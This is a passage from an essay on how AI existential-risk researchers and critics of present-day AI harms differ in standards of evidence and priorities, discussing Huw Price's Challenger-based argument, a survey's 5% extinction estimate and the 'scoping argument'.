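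The two sides also have different standards of evidence. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled a supplier's engineers, who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

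Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%, which is 500,000 times Price's limit.

Price makes a strong case for studying the risk, but his principle is no help in deciding how to divide a budget between that and anything else. The 5% is also a different kind of number from the 1 in 100, because NASA's engineers were judging a spacecraft that already existed, while nobody has built a superintelligence. Price regards this as a difference of degree, because risk managers always have to rely on rough expert judgement. But knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone an expert on how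 governments and armies would respond to one. The early critics usually have better evidence that a harm exists, though their evidence of how many people it has affected is often no better.

Existential-risk researchers complain that engineers can't easily turn the critics' demands for justice or inclusion into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument." The complaint is fair for some of the broader demands, but not for a count of errors by skin shade or a list of the websites in a dataset.

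Evidence cannot settle whose harm should come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a charge that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer countries. The usual reply is that extinction would kill people in poorer countries too. Koçak and colleagues' low figure for disputes over values may understate this disagreement, because they compared optimists with pessimists, and someone who puts present victims first may be neither. A donor who believes that society owes most to those it is already harming could fund an audit of hiring software instead of research on controlling future systems, even while accepting that the research might save more lives.
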